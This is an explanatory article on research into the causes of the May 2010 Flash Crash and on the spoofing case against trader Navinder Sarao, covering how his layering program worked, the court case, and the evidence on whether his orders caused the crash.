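David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked for trouble before the program started. Their measure, VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), estimates how one-sided trading is. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume V, estimates how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers, and averages the difference over the last n buckets:

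VPIN = (1/n) · Σ |V(buy) − V(sell)| / V

If a bucket of 40,000 contracts contains 26,000 bought aggressively and 14,000 sold aggressively, the difference of 12,000 gives the bucket a value of 0.3. A high average across buckets is supposed to show market makers that they are trading against better-informed traders, whose orders the three economists call "toxic" order flow. They reported abnormally high readings in the hours before the crash. If they were right, market makers already had reason to withdraw, and the program started in a market that was close to breaking down. This fits well with the joint report's account of depth falling earlier in the day.

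In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that VPIN peaked after the crash, that it predicted short-run volatility poorly, and that any success it had came mainly from a mechanical link with trading intensity. VPIN's inventors estimated buying and selling from price changes, so a busy, volatile hour can register as one-sided trading even if no trader has private information. This criticism weakens the case for using VPIN as a warning signal, but it doesn't affect the evidence that buyers were disappearing, because the CFTC staff counted buyers' orders directly.

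More recent work gives little reason to expect any reliable warning, although Yueshen had hoped that widening price gaps between exchanges might give investors three to ten minutes' notice. Menkveld's *When Prices Dislocate* (2025) describes a study with Lucas Saru and Shihao Yu of futures on the EuroSTOXX 50, an index of large euro-area companies. They found 2,637 exceptional price jumps between 2020 and 2023, the largest of them nearly 1% in ten seconds. Even with confidential data on who was trading, as well as the public order book, they could predict almost none of the jumps.

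The European study also found that more people traded during the jumps, including some who had not traded earlier in the day, and that jumps were smaller when a more diverse set of sellers supplied liquidity. Menkveld sees this as a sign of resilience. On 6 May, in contrast, the price fell for 13 minutes before enough long-term buyers entered the market. A sample of ten-second jumps from years without a comparable crash can show how markets usually absorb a shock, but it offers little evidence about why one failed to do so in 2010.

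### How far should the sale have moved the price?

Kyle and Obizhaeva took a more theoretical approach in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. They compared the Flash Crash with four other episodes of heavy selling: the crashes of 1929 and 1987, George Soros's trades just after the 1987 crash, and the French bank Société Générale's sale of a rogue trader's positions in 2008. For each, they asked how far an order of that size should have moved the price. Albert Kyle was also one of Kirilenko's co-authors, so the two teams were not independent.

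Kyle and Anna Obizhaeva argue that judging an order by its share of daily volume, as people usually do, is misleading in very active markets. By that measure, Durkin's 1.3% sounds small. Traders in such markets make many more separate decisions to buy or sell each day, and these mostly cancel out, so an order for 1% of the volume stands out more than it would in a quiet stock. In their theory, an order's effect on price, relative to the market's usual daily price swings, grows with the cube root of trading activity (dollar volume multiplied by volatility). If one market is a thousand times as active as another, an order for the same share of volume has ten times the effect.

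Even so, by the theory's estimate, the size of the order alone cannot explain the crash. The theory predicts a fall of well under 1% for the 75,000 contracts, and the E-mini fell 5.1%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the sale made the fall worse. According to the joint report, the same seller had carried out a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the program took about twenty minutes. Speed is a reasonable explanation for the gap, but the theory does not measure how much it matters. Much of the fall could equally have come from the thin order book or other traders' reactions.

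Theories of a self-reinforcing shortage of buyers may explain the rest. Cespa and Vives (2025) describe a market that can settle into more than one state, so that an initial lack of liquidity can turn into a rout. In the bad state, the traders who face the highest costs also trade most intensely, much as the large seller did. More dealers who are always in the market would help, as would more information about order flow. Such a model could explain why earlier hedges of similar size had passed without a crash, though it cannot show which state the E-mini was in at 2:32.

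Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"?* (2011), built an artificial market. Its trading programs included market makers, trend followers, investors who placed random orders, and arbitrageurs who traded an index against its shares. After nine simulations, they found no direct link between the crash and high-frequency trading itself. They thought it more likely that too many strategies had responded to the same signals in the same way. In their earlier work, the market had broken down once such systematic traders made up somewhere between 60% and 80% of participants.

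They were also warier of halts than Kirilenko and his co-authors. Nobody could use the E-mini for arbitrage during its five-second halt, so the halt would have cut the link between futures and shares. They argued that safety mechanisms triggered at different times in different markets may have made matters worse. A simulation can show only that a crash could happen this way, but the point about timing agrees with what trading firms told the SEC about their own pauses.

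### The complete order book

In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin used data that Kirilenko's trading records lacked. They rebuilt the whole E-mini order book to the millisecond, including orders that traders cancelled before anyone could trade against them. They also studied the data feeds that traders were watching at the time.

They concluded that the data were consistent with the joint report's explanation that a large sale, carried out in a particularly disruptive way, hit a market already under strain. They supported this with a simulation in which such a sale could produce a flash crash without any important news. They were careful about cause and effect because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the large order, outsiders do not have the code of the programs that were trading, and several possible causes were at work at once.

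Their support carries some weight because it comes from different data on the same market. But the exchange's public messages do not identify traders, so the order book alone cannot show whether a high-frequency firm or a pension fund cancelled a given order.

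## The Sarao case and what its evidence adds

In 2015, US authorities attributed some of the orders that had vanished from the E-mini's book on 6 May 2010 to Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. He was the only employee of his company, Nav Sarao Futures, but he traded as much as large firms did. On 4 May, two days before the crash, he traded 130,030 E-mini contracts, the fifth-highest volume in the market, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015).

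### How the layering program worked

Sarao bought and sold quickly to profit from small price movements, and normally held no contracts overnight. Spoofing let him create some of those movements. In early 2009 he told a programmer by email that when he was "short" (had sold contracts he still had to buy back), he wanted to "spoof" the market down. These emails appear in the CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which settled the civil case. Other traders kept trading against his fake orders, and he complained that this was costing him money. That June he asked the company behind his trading software for a "cancel if close" function.

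A run on 4 May shows how the finished program worked. Shortly after noon, the lowest price at which E-mini contracts were on offer was 1,172.50. Sarao switched the program on with a mouse click, and it placed four sell orders of 600 contracts each at 1,173.25, 1,173.50, 1,173.75 and 1,174.00. A buyer would have had to take every cheaper contract before reaching them. The exchange shows traders the total number of contracts at each of the ten best prices on each side of the book, so they could see the extra 2,400 contracts but not that one person had placed them all.

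When the best offer rose or fell, the program moved all four orders with it, usually within half a second. It changed each order about 152 times. After twelve minutes it cancelled them all without selling any contracts. Sarao ran the program 31 times that day.

Many traders and trading programs compare the number of buy and sell orders to judge where the price is heading. Sarao wanted them to see many sellers and lower their prices. While the fake orders were in place, he sold contracts and bought them back more cheaply. After cancelling the orders, he bought contracts and sold them at a profit as the price recovered.

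The price movements were small. The CFTC found that a typical run lasted about seven minutes, during which the E-mini fell by an average of more than one tick. Each tick is worth $12.50 per contract, which amounts to a large sum for someone trading tens of thousands of contracts a day. Some of the falls might have happened anyway. Sarao told the UK's financial regulator that he used such orders when he thought the market "excessively weak or strong", although he also claimed, falsely, that he rarely did so.

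### The orders of 6 May

The most detailed account of Sarao's trading on the day of the crash comes from an affidavit by an FBI agent, Gregory LaBerta (2015), in *Criminal Complaint*. The times below include the earlier findings on the large seller and the trading halt:

| Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:20 a.m. | Sarao first runs the program, with four orders totalling 2,100 contracts, for about six minutes |
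| 12:17 p.m. | He starts a much longer run, with five orders of 600 contracts |
| 1:33 p.m. | He begins adding brief sell orders by hand, each for 188 or 289 contracts |
| 2:13 p.m. | He adds a sixth layered order, making 3,600 contracts |
| 2:32 p.m. | The large seller's program starts |
| 2:40:12 p.m. | Sarao cancels all six layered orders |
| About 2:42 p.m. | The steepest part of the fall begins |
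| 2:45 p.m. | His manual orders end |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange halts trading at the low |

The long run lasted 143 minutes. The layered orders were worth between $170 million and a little over $200 million, and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Sarao also placed 135 manual orders totaling 32,046 contracts, and cancelled 132 of those orders. Counting a contract each time its order changed, he modified more than 20 million contracts that day, while the rest of the market modified fewer than 19 million.

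The CFTC and LaBerta both stressed that Sarao's 3,600 contracts almost equalled the entire buy side of the order book when he cancelled them. LaBerta used "order book" to mean only the ten price levels that traders can see. Gregg Berman of the SEC had put all the waiting buy orders at about 15,000 contracts by 2:40, so Sarao's orders came to roughly a quarter of the full buy side.

He made $879,018 that day. That is almost the same as the $876,823 he had made on 4 May, when there was no crash.

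### Charges, plea and sentence

LaBerta signed his affidavit in February 2015, and British police arrested Sarao at his parents' house on 21 April. A US grand jury indicted him in September on 22 counts: one of wire fraud, ten of commodities fraud, ten of price manipulation and one of spoofing. He was not charged with causing the crash, though a news item from UC Santa Cruz (2016) described him as "indicted on charges of causing the flash crash".

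Britain extradited Sarao on 7 November 2016. Two days later, under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. The fraud count covered his scheme from 2009 to 2014, including 6 May 2010. The spoofing count concerned five orders he placed on one day in March 2014. US law did not ban spoofing in futures markets by name until July 2011, so the CFTC treated his 2010 conduct as price manipulation in its order.

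Sarao agreed to forfeit $12.9 million, the profit that prosecutors attributed to his fake orders. He had made about $40 million trading the E-mini between 2010 and 2014, so by their estimate about two thirds of his profits did not come from spoofing. In the civil case, the court ordered him to give up the same $12.9 million, with credit for what he paid in the criminal case, and to pay a $25.7 million penalty. It also permanently banned him from trading on US futures exchanges.

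The sentencing guidelines recommended 78 to 97 months in prison. Prosecutors asked for no further time in jail, citing Sarao's "extraordinary cooperation" against other market cheats. They also cited his autism diagnosis and the loss of most of his gains to fraudsters, according to City A.M.'s *US recommends no jail time for flash crash trader*. While cooperating, he spent days taking investigators through videos he had made, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader*. On 28 January 2020, Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a London jail and a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

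The Justice Department now lists the criminal case as closed. The latest development on its case page, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, is a preliminary order from December 2023 for the forfeiture of another $570,557.

### What Sarao admitted about the crash

Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed the E-mini on 6 May. In the plea agreement's statement of facts, he admitted using the layering program "extensively" that day to create a false sense of supply and drive prices down. The statement does not mention the crash.

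In the civil case, Sarao agreed with the CFTC that his conduct that day had "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance" in the E-mini. The order cites the CFTC and SEC staffs' preliminary report of May 2010 for the claim that such an imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, which in turn contributed to the crash. The order contains no finding that Sarao caused the crash.

He also admitted everything in the CFTC's original complaint, which used stronger language. It alleged that the imbalance "contributed to market conditions that caused the E-mini S&P price to fall" by 3.61%. But that figure covers the period from 12:17 to 2:40, and most of the fall in the crash came afterwards.

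LaBerta went furthest in the heading "SARAO's Manipulative Activity Contributed to the Flash Crash". In the text under it, he wrote more cautiously that Sarao had added to an imbalance that was one cause of the crash "among other factors". By the time of the sentencing, BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Culprit Seen as Childlike Gamer Not Fit for Prison* had restated this as authorities saying that he "helped start" the crash.

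Sarao's admissions are good evidence of what he did and intended, but he could know no better than anyone else how thousands of other traders had responded. The settlement also forbids him to deny the CFTC's allegations in public, so we can infer little from his silence since then.

### Could his orders have caused the crash?

The timing counts against it. Sarao cancelled the layered orders five minutes and sixteen seconds before the low, and before the steepest part of the fall. According to the CFTC, the price typically rebounded when he switched the program off, but this time it collapsed. He kept placing manual orders until about 2:45, but he usually cancelled such orders within two seconds. At two seconds each, all 135 would have been visible for a total of four and a half minutes out of 72.

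His orders could still have done damage after they were gone if they had driven away buyers who then stayed away. They were in the order book for the first eight minutes of the large sale, when buyers were most needed. But sell orders would probably have outnumbered buy orders even without his. If his 3,600 contracts were at most 29% of the visible sell orders at 2:40, other traders were offering at least 8,800, more than twice the visible buy orders.

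The CFTC supported its case with an affidavit by the economist Terry Hendershott, who linked imbalances in the order book to later price changes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the same link on 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, using this equation:

r(t) = β₀ + β₁·d(t−1) + ε(t)

Here r is the percentage change in the E-mini's price over five seconds, and d is the number of contracts offered for sale minus the number bid for, at chosen price levels, five seconds earlier. The coefficient β₁ measures how far an excess of sell orders moves the price, and ε is again the unexplained part.

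They found that 2,400 extra contracts at the fourth to seventh price levels, where Sarao usually placed his orders, lowered the price by 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, and the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt. When they left 6 May out of the data, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They reported that Hendershott's estimate for the whole visible book was about as small as theirs.

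Sarao's orders stood in the book for over two hours, so comparing only five seconds of their pressure with the whole crash may understate his influence. If 3,600 contracts had pushed the price down at the estimated rate every five seconds from 12:17 to 2:40, the total fall would have been about 35 basis points, roughly a tenth of what the E-mini lost in that time. This calculation errs toward overstating his influence, since he had only 3,000 contracts in the book for most of that time.

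The same estimate implies a fall of about one basis point over a typical seven-minute run of the program. A tick was about two basis points, so the fall is about half a tick, which is not far from the CFTC's own average. An effect of this size was enough to make Sarao rich but far too small to cause a crash by itself.

These are averages from mostly ordinary days, and a market short of buyers may react more strongly. After Sarao's arrest, Kirilenko told a magazine columnist, whose column Psychotactics reproduced, that trading programs look at the market "through a magnifying glass". Aldrich and colleagues accept that some programs could have been watching for imbalances deep in the order book, and that nobody can now rule out a chain reaction. They still consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash, and argue that even if the orders did cause it, nobody, including Sarao,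 could have foreseen it.

Sarao ran the layering program for 212 minutes on 27 April and 254 minutes on 5 May, compared with about 265 on 6 May. Neither of the earlier days ended in a crash. Aldrich and his co-authors found similarly lopsided order books on several days in late April and early May. This shows that layering was not enough on its own to cause a crash, though it could have mattered in combination with something else. The same reasoning applies to the large seller, whose earlier, slower sale had caused no crash either.

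The three researchers' simulation cannot show which mattered more, because it included no spoofers. When ordinary traders made 60% of the moves, adding selling pressure like the large seller's raised the share of runs that ended in a crash from 45% to 54%.

### Why the 2010 inquiry missed him

After the arrest, Kirilenko told Bloomberg that the two agencies had based their study of the futures mainly on completed transactions. Orders that Sarao had cancelled would not have appeared in it. This explains why Sarao's layering is absent from the Kirilenko paper, but only partly explains its absence from the joint report, because the agencies' staffs had also rebuilt the E-mini's order book, which would have included his 3,600 contracts.

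Connecting those contracts to a person was difficult because an order book that shows only totals at each price doesn't identify traders. Investigators needed the individual order messages, which carried a code for the trader who had entered each order. Analysts working for the prosecution later used Sarao's code to follow his orders. Melin's *CFTC Does Not Have Regular Access To Flash Crash "Spoofing" Data* reports that the CFTC did not have regular access to the data needed to detect spoofing.

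The audit trail would have included Sarao's many completed trades, but nothing about them would have marked him out as a spoofer. On 4 May his position swung from more than 2,000 contracts bought to more than 1,500 sold, and he repeated the cycle several times. Under the Kirilenko paper's criteria, an account trading his volume would have counted as an intermediary only if its typical swing was no more than about 650 contracts. He was therefore probably one of the thousands of "opportunistic traders", although the paper names no accounts. Its main text, published two years after his arrest, mentions neither him nor spoofing.

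CME, which runs the exchange, already knew about his cancellations. In March 2010 it alerted his broker to a burst of error messages, and the broker's staff found he was deleting "a huge amount of orders a second". Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what "high frequency geeks" did all day. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, CME also warned him about orders he had placed and cancelled before the market opened in 2008 and 2009. Later that month he told his broker that he had called CME "and told em to kiss my ass".

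In July, while the CFTC and SEC staffs were still investigating, the German exchange Eurex asked Sarao about similar behaviour on its market. He replied that his orders were "100% at risk, 100% of the time" and that he entered and deleted all of them by hand.

None of these inquiries was about his trading on the afternoon of 6 May. The case against Sarao began with a whistleblower who had studied the crash independently, according to the whistleblower's lawyer, Shayne Stevenson, in HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco*.
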